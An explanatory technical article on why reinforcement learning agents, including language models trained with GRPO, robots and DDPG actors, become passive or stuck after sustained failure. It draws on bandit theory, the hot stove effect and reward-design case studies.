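# Why learning agents become passive after sustained failure

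## What does it mean for a learning agent to become passive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number, the *reward*, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way. Some of these agents settle into *passivity*, meaning that they wait, refuse, stop early or produce some other low-effort output when they could do something useful. This often follows a long stretch without reward, but there is a step between the missing reward and the passivity, which one failed training run illustrates.

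*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a first serious attempt to train a language model by reinforcement learning. A checking program gave each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The task was so hard for the model that no answer ever passed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Each step consisted of sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model.

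The model learned nothing from the reward during 156 steps of failure, because of how these algorithms turn rewards into changes to the model. It did not learn that the task was hopeless, or that a blank answer would have done just as well.

### The basic terms, with one small robot

Suppose a robot can either fetch a ball from a distant room or wait at its dock. Waiting is a *no-op*, an action that leaves the world as it is. The robot's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and at first it chooses the trip half the time. Delivering the ball earns a reward of 1, and each step of driving subtracts 0.02 from the reward for the electricity used.

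The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole attempt. *Discounting* shrinks each reward by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a ball after a 20-step drive, and electricity costs 0.02 per step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the delivery is worth $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ when the robot sets off. The discounted cost of electricity is about 0.26, so the trip returns 0.10, while waiting returns 0. If electricity cost 0.03 per step instead, the trip would return about −0.03, and the robot would do best by staying where it is.

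A *value function* gives the expected return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions: $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. If the robot chooses only once, at the dock, between making the whole trip and waiting, its half-and-half policy has a value of 0.05, setting off has an advantage of +0.05, and waiting has an advantage of −0.05.

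The robot starts without any of these numbers. It has to estimate them by *exploration*, which means trying actions that are untested or look inferior, for instance by picking an action at random one time in ten.

A *policy-gradient* method skips the bookkeeping of values and adjusts the policy directly. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. After each action, the basic update is

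$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The advantage determines whether the parameters move along that direction or against it, and how far. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Current language-model training still uses this rule almost unchanged. For example, the loss in *C-GRPO* (2026) is the advantage times the log-probability of the answer, plus one penalty term, and the paper identifies the gradient of this loss as REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

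If the advantage is zero, the update is zero. Most of the confusion about unrewarded agents comes from overlooking this.

### Why the failed answers moved nothing

For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. The advantage needs a baseline, some notion of an average score to compare with. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, the method behind nearly all of Verma's runs, gets one by sampling a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scoring each against the others:

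$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. A rare success gets a stronger signal. If only one answer in eight succeeds, it gets about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

When all eight answers fail, the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each answer's advantage is zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by a spread of zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient is exactly zero whenever all rewards in a group equal the same constant. The same is therefore true if all eight answers are perfect, or if all eight receive a penalty of −1. A penalty can push a GRPO policy only if some answers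 in the group don't receive it.

The full objective has a second part. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. The last term, the *KL anchor*, penalizes the model for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a robot that began at 50/50 and now drives 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. *Learn from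 the Gap* (2026) notes that many recent variants leave the anchor out.

Some objectives also add a bonus for *entropy*, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. The robot's entropy is 0.69 at 50/50 and 0.06 at 99/1.

An entropy bonus and a KL anchor can both move a policy when the reward cannot, but neither favours waiting as such. The entropy bonus pulls the robot back towards 50/50. The KL anchor pulls it back towards its starting policy, and so out of passivity unless that policy was already passive. At the start of training, the divergence from the starting policy is zero, its minimum, so the anchor exerts no pull. A GRPO run that fails from its first step therefore stays where it began, with or without an anchor. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) state that zero rewards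 likewise yield zero gradients in small language models and leave the parameters unchanged.

Older kinds of agent lead to a similar conclusion. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) argues that an agent whose every reward is zero has no reason to prefer any action, and that most algorithms then choose evenly at random. This is true of agents with an exploration rule or entropy bonus that favours even choice. A bare policy-gradient learner instead keeps its old habits, and the robot does not settle at its dock in either case.

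Two complications arise when an agent succeeds at first and then stops succeeding. First, optimizers usually use *momentum*, which means each step repeats a fraction of the previous one, as in the update rule that *Predictable GRPO* (2026) gives. With a fraction of 0.9, the parameters keep moving for a total of nine times the last step before they stop. Second, some methods use a running average or a second network as their baseline. After a period of success that baseline is above zero, so a reward of zero produces a negative advantage, and the update makes the latest action less likely until the baseline has come down. This applies to whatever the agent just did, so a robot that waited and got nothing becomes less likely to wait.

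### Four conditions that look alike from outside

A motionless robot or a flat reward curve fits several quite different states of affairs. Each calls for its own measurement.

| Condition | What is happening | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal inaction | Doing nothing really earns the most under the stated objective | True value of acting: make the agent act, and the average return comes out below that of waiting |
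| Mistaken inaction | The agent underrates acting and no longer gathers the evidence that would correct it | Action counts: acting has the higher true value, yet the agent has almost stopped trying it |
| Stalled learning | The training signal is zero, whatever the policy happens to be doing | Gradient size: the reward-driven part is at or near zero |
| Degenerate output | Output has no useful content, such as repeated characters or one template for every input | Output diversity, both within one input and across inputs |

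Suppose the robot's first three trips ended at a closed door. Each trip earned nothing and had a net reward of −0.26, so the robot estimates that setting off is worth −0.26 and stays home. The next day someone opens the door. The trip is now worth +0.10, but the robot can't learn this because it no longer leaves. A second robot also stays home, but it is right to do so because its electricity costs 0.03 per step. Since the two robots behave the same way, we can only tell them apart by sending them both out.

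In this test, the experimenter has to force the robot to make the whole trip, because $Q_\pi$ assumes by definition that the agent returns to its own policy after the first action. If the experimenter forces the mistaken robot to drive only one step, it then stops, having lost 0.02 and gained nothing, which makes acting look worse than it is.

Gradient size can also be misleading, because the total includes the KL anchor and the entropy bonus. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied within each prompt. The task gradient grew with that variation, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. The model can therefore keep changing on prompts where every attempt gets the same reward, but for reasons unrelated to the task. Verma advises logging the share of *zero-variance groups*, which are sets of answers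 that all received the same reward, because the loss curve may keep moving after learning has stopped.

Wang and colleagues measure the diversity of a model's reasoning $Z$ by splitting its entropy into two parts, $H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$. The first part, the mutual information, is how much the reasoning depends on the input $X$. The second is how much the reasoning varies for a given input. A model can lose the dependence but keep the variety by rewording the same boilerplate for every problem, and its entropy can still look normal. To detect this, they test whether a piece of reasoning is more likely under the prompt that produced it than under the other prompts in a batch. With 64 prompts, a model that ignores its input scores 1.56%, the same as chance. Across their runs, a measure of this dependence correlated moderately with final performance (+0.39), while the entropy measures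 correlated slightly negatively.

The categories can also overlap. For example, if a model already replies "I don't know" to everything, all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward. Every group then has zero reward variance, so the gradient that might have undone the habit is zero. Stalled learning thus preserves passivity that it did not cause.

### Failure without a fixed destination

Unlike in the 156 steps at zero, the policy did change in one of Verma's later runs. That run trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, with a pass-or-fail reward and neither a KL anchor nor an entropy bonus. Almost every attempt failed. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to roughly four tokens, a few word fragments instead of a code edit.

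Verma thinks the model settled on a short, safe output because correct answers were out of reach. The formula above makes that hard to accept as it stands, because groups in which every attempt failed contributed nothing, and this run had no other term to move the weights. The push toward short answers must have come from the few groups that contained a success. The run does not show why those groups favoured four-token answers.

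After several repairs, including partial rewards for actions such as running commands and producing output, a sixth version stayed stable to step 146. Its average reward was 0.18, compared with 0.20 at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. This model was not passive, because it still had a gradient to follow, but following it produced activity that fixed no bugs.

Prakash and Buvanesh produced a similar split with a single method on a path-finding task. When the model nearly always fails, the method gives failed answers a large negative weight, so it can make large updates even without any successes. With a weak KL anchor, the outputs degenerated into repeated characters. When the anchor started strong and then relaxed, training stayed stable but the model learned nothing. The success rate was zero in both cases.

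Sustained failure left one model unchanged, reduced another's output to four tokens, and kept a third active to no purpose. These few runs are not a controlled comparison, but they are enough to rule out a general law that failure causes inaction. Zero reward does not in itself push an agent towards doing nothing. If an agent does become passive, something else must have led it to favour waiting over acting: a penalty for moving, an outdated estimate, a penalty it can avoid by refusing, or perhaps some counterpart of *learned helplessness*, the passivity that psychologists have studied in animals after shocks they could not control.

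## When is doing nothing the best choice, and when is it an error that cannot correct itself?

Let each try cost $c$, succeed with probability $p$ and pay a prize $R$ when it succeeds, while waiting costs and pays nothing. A try then gains $pR - c$ on average, so acting pays only if

$$pR > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{R}$$

With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the break-even point is a success rate of 10%. An agent that succeeds 8% of the time loses 0.02 per try and should stop. An agent that succeeds 15% of the time gains 0.05 per try and should carry on, although 85% of its tries fail. Frequent failure therefore doesn't settle whether to quit. (A language model that loses marks for wrong answers faces a similar inequality when it could say "I don't know" instead.)

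Discounting raises the probability of success needed to justify trying when the prize comes later than the penalty for trying. If the agent incurs a penalty $c$ now and the prize $R$ arrives $d$ steps later, trying is worthwhile only when $p\gamma^d R > c$. At departure, the robot's ball had a discounted value of 0.36 and the drive had a discounted penalty of 0.26, so the trip is worthwhile only if the distant door is open more than about 72% of the time. Without discounting, the ball would be worth 1 and the penalty would be 0.40, so 40% would be enough. If the door is open half the time, staying home is optimal only because of discounting.

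Delay between tries has no such effect. An agent that knows $p$ and tries at every step forever collects $(pR-c)/(1-\gamma)$, which has the same sign as $pR-c$ for any $\gamma$. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know $p$.

### Nine failures in a row

Take an agent that starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a *uniform prior*. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. After $n$ straight failures the estimate is

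$$\hat p_n = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The agent's estimate of its chance of success starts at 1/2, drops to 1/3 after one failure and reaches 1/10 after eight. The cost of a try is again 0.1 and the prize is 1, so after eight failures a *myopic* agent, which compares only the next try with waiting, is indifferent. If it tries once more and fails, its estimate drops to 1/11, or about 0.091, and it quits.

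Now suppose the true $p$ is 0.15, so that each try is worth 0.05. The probability of nine straight failures is $0.85^9 \approx 0.23$, so about 23% of such agents quit at the first opportunity. Although they made no arithmetic mistake, their estimate stays at 1/11 permanently because waiting yields no evidence about $p$.

More agents quit later, because an early success only postpones the danger. The myopic rule amounts to quitting once the number of tries reaches $10s + 9$. Keep a count of tries minus ten times successes. It rises by 1 with each failure, falls by 9 with each success, and the agent quits when it reaches 9. Let $x$ be the probability that the count ever climbs one step above its present level. Either the next try fails, which does it at once, or the next try succeeds and leaves ten steps to climb:

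$$x = 0.85 + 0.15\,x^{10}$$

The relevant solution is $x \approx 0.906$, and the probability of climbing all nine steps is $x^9 \approx 0.41$. So 41% of these agents eventually abandon an option that would have rewarded them, while the other 59% keep choosing it forever and their estimates settle at 0.15.

This error doesn't require bad luck. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes agents who choose one after another between two actions with fixed but unknown rewards, each seeing what the earlier ones earned. The first agent picks the action with the higher expected reward. If that action's reward turns out to exceed the expected reward of the other, every later agent picks it too, and nobody tries the other action, even though it may be better. An agent who experimented would alone risk a lower reward, while most of the benefit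 would go to later agents. A single myopic agent fails to explore for a similar reason, because it ignores the benefit to itself later.

### Looking ahead helps, but not completely

After nine failures, the agent still assigns a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, to $p$ exceeding 0.1. A far-sighted agent takes into account what it would do if $p$ turned out to be that high.

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95 per try. A tenth try loses 0.009 on average, but it has a 1/11 chance of succeeding and raising the estimate to 2/12. Each later try would then look worth 0.067, and all of them together $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 19$ times as much, or about 1.27. Multiplying by the 1/11 chance of success gives a *value of information*, meaning what the agent expects to gain by acting on what it learns, of 0.115. This is more than ten times the loss, so the agent should try again. The value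 of information still exceeds the loss after twelve failures, so a far-sighted agent makes at least thirteen tries before it gives up.

The best possible agent with this prior and discount factor still gives up, after somewhere between 13 and 23 straight failures. Even if the next try would reveal $p$ exactly, which is more than any real try can do, after 23 failures it would lose 0.060 on average, and perfect knowledge of $p$ would be worth only 0.055. Foresight therefore makes the error rarer, but the error is still permanent. When the true $p$ is 0.15, the probability of starting with that many failures is between 2% (for 23 failures) and 12% (for 13).

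Mathematicians call this problem a *one-armed bandit*, after the slot machine: one option with unknown odds, and one safe option that pays a known amount. (Paying 0.1 for each try is equivalent to giving up a safe income of 0.1.) The solution uses the *Gittins index*, the safe payment per step that would leave the agent indifferent between the two. If $r_t$ is the reward from the unknown option at step $t$, and $T$ is any rule for when to stop, the index is

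$$G = \sup_{T \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\right]}$$

The agent should use the unknown option as long as its index exceeds the safe payment. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reproduces some values that Gittins published in 1979 for $\gamma = 0.75$ and a prize of 1. The counts in the table below include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which represent the uniform prior.

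| Successes and failures counted | Estimated $p$ | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no tries yet) | 0.50 | 0.621 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.426 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.318 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.576 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.555 |

The index is always above the estimate, and the difference is how much immediate reward a far-sighted agent will give up to learn. In the rows with an estimate of 0.50, this difference shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) discusses the general property that, at the same average, a more certain belief gives a lower index.

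Once the risky option's index falls to the safe payment, the agent takes the safe payment and receives no further evidence about the risky option, so the index stays the same and the agent makes the same choice at the next step. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2015) proves for a broader class of such problems that an agent that spends only a finite time on the risky option never learns that option's true quality, even in the limit.

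The economist Michael Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can charge one of several prices and doesn't know how well the product would sell at each. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never find out which price is best. This is called *incomplete learning*, and it isn't specific to pricing. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that when the options are independent and the future is discounted, there is always some probability that the decision maker optimally settles on the worse one. Each later step then loses the same amount, so the expected loss compared with always choosing the best option grows without limit.

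This result depends on discounting. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, recounts Frank Kelly's 1981 finding that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the Gittins rule for two unknown options becomes "choose the one with fewer failures so far". Under that rule, the agent leaves an option that keeps failing but returns to it once the other has failed more often, so it abandons neither for good.

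The options must also be uninformative about each other. Jacko describes a 1956 result for two options whose success probabilities add up to 1. The myopic rule is optimal there because each outcome is evidence about both options. Waiting is different because a robot at its dock learns nothing about the door.

An agent that quits after 23 failures may have followed the best policy available to it and still be wrong, because the true value of acting is positive. *Mistaken inaction* describes the outcome and doesn't imply that the agent reasoned badly.

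### Errors that go only one way

If the myopic agent's true $p$ is 0.05 instead of 0.15, each try loses 0.05 on average. The count from the nine-failures example then drifts upwards by half a step per try, so every agent eventually reaches the quitting point, after 18 tries on average. All the agents that should quit do so, but so do 41% of those that should carry on. An agent that overrates acting discovers its error because it keeps acting, whereas one that underrates acting stops and so never discovers its error.

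Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They offered it as another explanation for behaviour that observers usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. On their account, a person or firm can seem naturally cautious when they have only stopped collecting evidence.

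Complete avoidance isn't necessary for the effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through a learner that samples an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. It takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The average of everything it has seen comes out at −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of such learners end with a negative figure. A first impression of +1 gets diluted by ten fresh samples and shrinks to about 0.17, whereas a first impression of −1 meets a single fresh sample and shrinks only to −0.67. With $k$ first samples, then $h$ more after a good start or $l$ more after a bad one, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the bias is

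$$-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)$$

The hot stove effect favours inaction because the bias is proportional to the noise. A no-op that always returns exactly zero has no noise, so the agent can underrate acting but not waiting. A learner that samples highly rated options more often will therefore tend to wait, even when acting has an equal or slightly higher true value and the learner has no built-in preference for rest. If it sampled more after bad results than after good ones, the bias would change sign and the learner would be too optimistic.

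Denrell also proves the bias for learners that move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, as many reinforcement-learning agents do. Perfect Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully remove it. Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but in Denrell's simulations 53.4% of the learners ended up with estimates below the true average of the options they faced, and 57.7% did when the noise variance was five times as large. The average belief was still right because the minority who overestimated were off by more.

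As long as the agent keeps taking some samples, the bias fades as they accumulate, but if it stops sampling entirely, the error persists indefinitely. Denrell cites experiments on people that support the effect, though choosing between gambles in a laboratory is very different from ceasing to act altogether.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

So far the agent has either tried or waited. Animals also choose how fast to work, and a slow animal can look much like one that has given up. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled a rat that presses a lever for food and picks a *latency* $\tau$, the time it takes over each action. Hurrying costs effort, $C_v/\tau$. Dawdling costs the rewards that the rat could have earned meanwhile, $\bar R \tau$, where $\bar R$ is its average net reward per unit of time. When the food depends on the number of presses, the sum of these two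 costs is smallest at

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{C_v}{\bar R}}$$

In a poorer environment, the agent loses less reward by waiting, so the best pace is slower. If the average reward falls to a quarter of its previous value, the best latency doubles. Since $\bar R$ is the same whatever the rat is doing, this applies to every action, including grooming. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats, for whom each pellet is worth more, do everything faster. It also helps distinguish a general slowdown from the hot stove effect, which makes the agent use one option less without changing the pace of the others.

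For an agent that repeats a single action, the break-even rule drops out of the same model. Each try nets $pR - c$ before the cost of hurrying, so $\bar R = (pR-c)/\tau - C_v/\tau^2$, which is largest at

$$\tau^* = \frac{2C_v}{pR - c}$$

With $C_v = 1$, an agent that nets 1 per try should act every 2 seconds, and one that nets 0.05 should act every 40 seconds. As $pR$ falls towards $c$, the interval grows without limit, and the agent stops when $pR = c$. An observer who watched the second agent for half a minute could easily mistake it for a passive one.

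A slow agent can still recover from a wrong estimate, though, because it keeps acting. Suppose the agent that nets 1 per try estimates its average reward at 0.0625 per second, when the best achievable is 0.25. It acts every 4 seconds and earns 0.1875 per second, three times what it expected. If it adopts that as its new estimate, it speeds up to one try every 2.3 seconds and earns 0.245 per second. After two rounds of experience, it has almost corrected the error. Only an estimate of zero or less would stop the agent entirely and prevent it from learning that the estimate was wrong.

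Niv and colleagues derived their result for well-trained animals whose average reward has settled, and left the course of learning for later work. They also proposed that the brain represents $\bar R$ by its background level of dopamine. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) found that changing dopamine in healthy volunteers affected how vigorously they responded, regardless of opportunity cost. This counts against the proposal about dopamine but does not affect the calculation of the best pace.

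### When the odds can change

The nine-failures agent knows the cost and the prize. Its tries are independent, and $p$ never changes. Because $p$ is constant, an old failure is as informative as a recent one, so the agent seems to lose little by quitting permanently.

Suppose an action never works at first, but at each step there is a 1% chance that it starts to work half the time from then on. If each try costs 0.1 and a success is worth 1, trying is worth 0.4 per step after the change. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that has quit for good forgoes about 360 on average. An agent that tries once every 50 steps wastes about 0.2 before the change and needs about 75 steps after it to get its first success, so it forgoes about 30 more. Checking occasionally therefore loses far less than quitting, but an agent following the fixed-$p$ model never checks again once the index is below the safe payment.

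Bandits whose options change even while unused are called *restless* bandits, and they are much harder to solve. Jacko describes an index that Peter Whittle proposed for them in 1988. Under some technical conditions, the index approaches optimality as the number of options grows, but it isn't optimal in general.

How an option changes can also depend on what the agent does. In Fryer and Harms's model, the risky option improves while the agent uses it and deteriorates while the agent plays safe, as skills do in a job. The optimal strategy is still a stopping rule, but if the agent quits by mistake, the risky option gets worse with every step the agent stays away.

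A learning agent is in this position whenever it learns something from its failed tries. If its success probability $p$ starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.01 with each try, it has about a 57% chance of failing all of the first nine. A myopic agent with a uniform prior will quit after those nine failures, even though its tenth try would have had a success probability of 0.11 and been the first with a positive expected net payoff.

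## Why does a reinforcement learning agent stop moving when reward never comes?

Unlike the agent that quit after nine failures, most reinforcement learning agents start without knowing the penalty for an attempt or the size of the reward, and they may make thousands of attempts before first receiving that reward. What they learn before then depends largely on what the designer penalizes.

### Three ways to charge for a search

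Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and an untrained agent that moves at random finds the goal once in 1,000 attempts. A skilled agent could reach it in 20 steps. To discourage wasted effort, the designer adds a penalty of 0.01 for either each move or each time step. In some environments, the agent can end the attempt early by leaving. The table gives the average undiscounted return and ignores the steps saved when the untrained agent happens to reach the goal early.

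| Charge | Wait for all 100 steps | Move at random | Leave on the first step | Walk straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per move | 0 | −0.999 | no exit | +0.80 |
| 0.01 per step | −1.00 | −0.999 | no exit | +0.80 |
| 0.01 per step, with an exit | −1.00 | −0.999 | −0.01 | +0.80 |

Walking to the goal is always best, but an agent that has never found the goal can only compare the other columns.

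When each move carries a penalty of 0.01, waiting beats random movement by almost a full point, and every attempt gives the agent evidence of this. Random movement would beat waiting only if the penalty were below 0.00001 per move. If the agent starts by moving on about half its steps, one attempt might contain 45 moves and another 55, with returns of −0.45 and −0.55. The attempt with fewer moves gets a positive advantage and the other a negative one, so each update makes moving a little rarer. GRPO divides by the spread of returns within the group, so even this small difference produces a full-sized update. The agent will probably stop moving long before its thousandth attempt.

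A lucky success may not undo this. An agent that moves on every step and reaches the goal on the last one earns 1 − 1.00 = 0, the same as if it had waited.

This inaction is mistaken, because taking the 20-step route to the goal would return 0.80. To show this, the experimenter has to force the agent along that route, and so must already know where the goal is. If the experimenter forced the agent to move at random instead, inaction would look optimal.

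Penalizing each time step instead of each move removes the advantage of waiting. It also somewhat helps an agent that keeps value estimates to explore. If all its estimates start at 0, the estimate for any action it tries drops below 0, so the untried actions look better and it tries those next. Under a penalty per move, only the estimates for moves drop, and waiting stays at 0. A GRPO learner doesn't get this help, because every failed attempt returns exactly −1.00 and learning stalls until the first success.

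An agent that can end an attempt early is again under pressure to give up. Leaving at once returns −0.01, and attempts that happen to end sooner score better, so the agent starts learning to leave in its first few batches. Searching for 20 steps before leaving would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 19%. A fall or a crash that ends the attempt has the same effect as leaving, unless the designer penalizes the agent for the steps it skipped.

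In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target up to five metres away within six seconds. Its main reward depended on where it was in the last second. Throughout the attempt it was penalised for motor torque, abrupt actions and the like, and these penalties were larger when it walked, so the policy learned to stand still until the last moment and then run.

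Discounting explains the delay. In the 100-step example, suppose the agent knows the 20-step route, the prize comes at the end no matter when the agent arrives, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The total discounted penalty for walking is about 0.18 if the agent walks at once and about 0.08 if it walks during the last 20 steps. The robot's wait was therefore optimal under the objective, but unwanted. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still more than half a metre from the target. They also added a bonus for moving in the right direction, which they removed once the robot earned half the maximum task reward.

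In teams, moving can reduce an agent's reward even if the designer set no penalty for it. Suppose two robots share a reward of 1 for each box delivered, and the first has learned to deliver a box 90% of the time. The second is still unskilled and gets in the way when it moves, which lowers the success rate to 60%. Its average return is therefore 0.3 lower when it moves than when it waits, so it learns to stay idle, even if two skilled robots could deliver twice as many boxes. Sunehag and colleagues described such "lazy agents" in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They addressed the problem by learning the team's value as a sum of values for each agent, so that an agent's estimate depends more on its own contribution.

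### Stuck at full speed

An agent can also settle on one useless action when movement is free. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, studied this in Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor speeds. DDPG trains two networks. The *critic* estimates $Q(s,a)$, and the *actor* outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ for each situation. The actor then shifts its action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises:

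$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \pi_\psi(s_i)}{\partial \psi}\right)^{T} \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_\psi(s_i)}$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the actor's parameters and $\alpha$ for its learning rate. Unlike the policy-gradient rule, this update contains no sampled reward. Rewards can affect the actor only by changing the critic's slope at the action the actor currently outputs.

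Matheron and colleagues tested DDPG on a very easy problem. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 per step in either direction. Any step to the left of 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With its usual exploration noise, DDPG learned the task in 94% of 10,000 runs. When the researchers made one action in ten completely random, about 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. In every failed run, the actor moved right at full speed from every position, even though the random actions kept earning the reward.

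The failure develops as follows.

1. Before the first reward, the critic's estimates are close to zero but not perfectly flat. The actor follows their accidental slopes and soon reaches an extreme, always −0.1 or always +0.1. Matheron and colleagues confirmed this in a version of the problem with no reward at all.
2. Suppose the actor has drifted to +0.1. When a random step to the left earns the reward, the critic learns that this step is worth 1. Every other step is worth $0 + \gamma Q(s', 0.1)$, where $s'$ is the next position. That is 0, because the actor will go on moving right and earn nothing.
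3. The critic's surface is now a cliff, with a value of 1 where $s + a < 0$ and 0 everywhere else. At the actor's own action, $a = 0.1$, the surface is flat.
4. A flat surface gives the actor no update, and since the actor stays the same, the critic's targets stay the same too. Both networks have stopped.

More evidence doesn't free a stuck actor. When Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's behaviour with perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps, the stuck actors remained stuck. In the hot stove effect, by contrast, the learner stays stuck because it stops getting evidence.

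Every run that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that took more than 1,600. A real network smooths the abrupt change in estimated value, usually leaving a slope that leads back to the reward. This is why the actor drifted the wrong way in about half of all runs but only 1% failed. Two changes raised the success rate to 100%: training the actor towards the best of 100 sampled actions, and switching to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm whose actor keeps some randomness.

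DDPG's drift explains why an agent stays stuck better than it explains why an agent stops moving. The stuck agent was moving as fast as it could. It would look passive only if the extreme action had no effect, as when a motor pushes a joint against its stop.

Penalizing every step doesn't rule out the same problem. Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov (2025), in *Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained TD3, a successor to DDPG, to move the atoms of a crystal until the forces on them were small. One version gave a reward of −1 for every step until the task was done. This should have directly minimized the number of steps, but the agent needed 79 on average, no better than with a smoother reward based on the logarithm of the forces. Trukhan and colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't reach the end early in training comes to value every action at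 $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the actor again has no gradient to follow. They didn't test this explanation, but they did observe agents whose actions became vanishingly small while the crystal was still short of its minimum, which is much closer to passivity than the behavior of Matheron's runaway actor.

### Bidding too little to win

A reward that drops abruptly can also trap an agent that has already learned something. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in a series of five auctions against a rival who always bid 5. A bid below 5 costs nothing and wins nothing, so it is equivalent to doing nothing. A winning bidder pays what it bid and collects the value of its purchases at the end, so the most profitable bids are just above 5.

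Learning to bid more profitably therefore moves the policy's bids closer to 5, the point below which they earn no reward. A single update that goes slightly too far puts most bids below 5. If every attempt in a batch then returns zero, learning stalls and plain REINFORCE can't bring the policy back.

At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic version improved and then dropped to near-zero reward for the rest of training. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic near one of these collapses, with two auctions left. A losing bid was truly worth about 10 and a winning bid just above 5 about 15, but the critic valued them at about 0 and −5. It included the payment for winning but valued everything that came later at about zero, so its feedback pushed the actor to stop winning. An agent that is penalized for each move and has never found the goal has the same problem, because its estimates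 include the immediate penalty but leave out the later reward.

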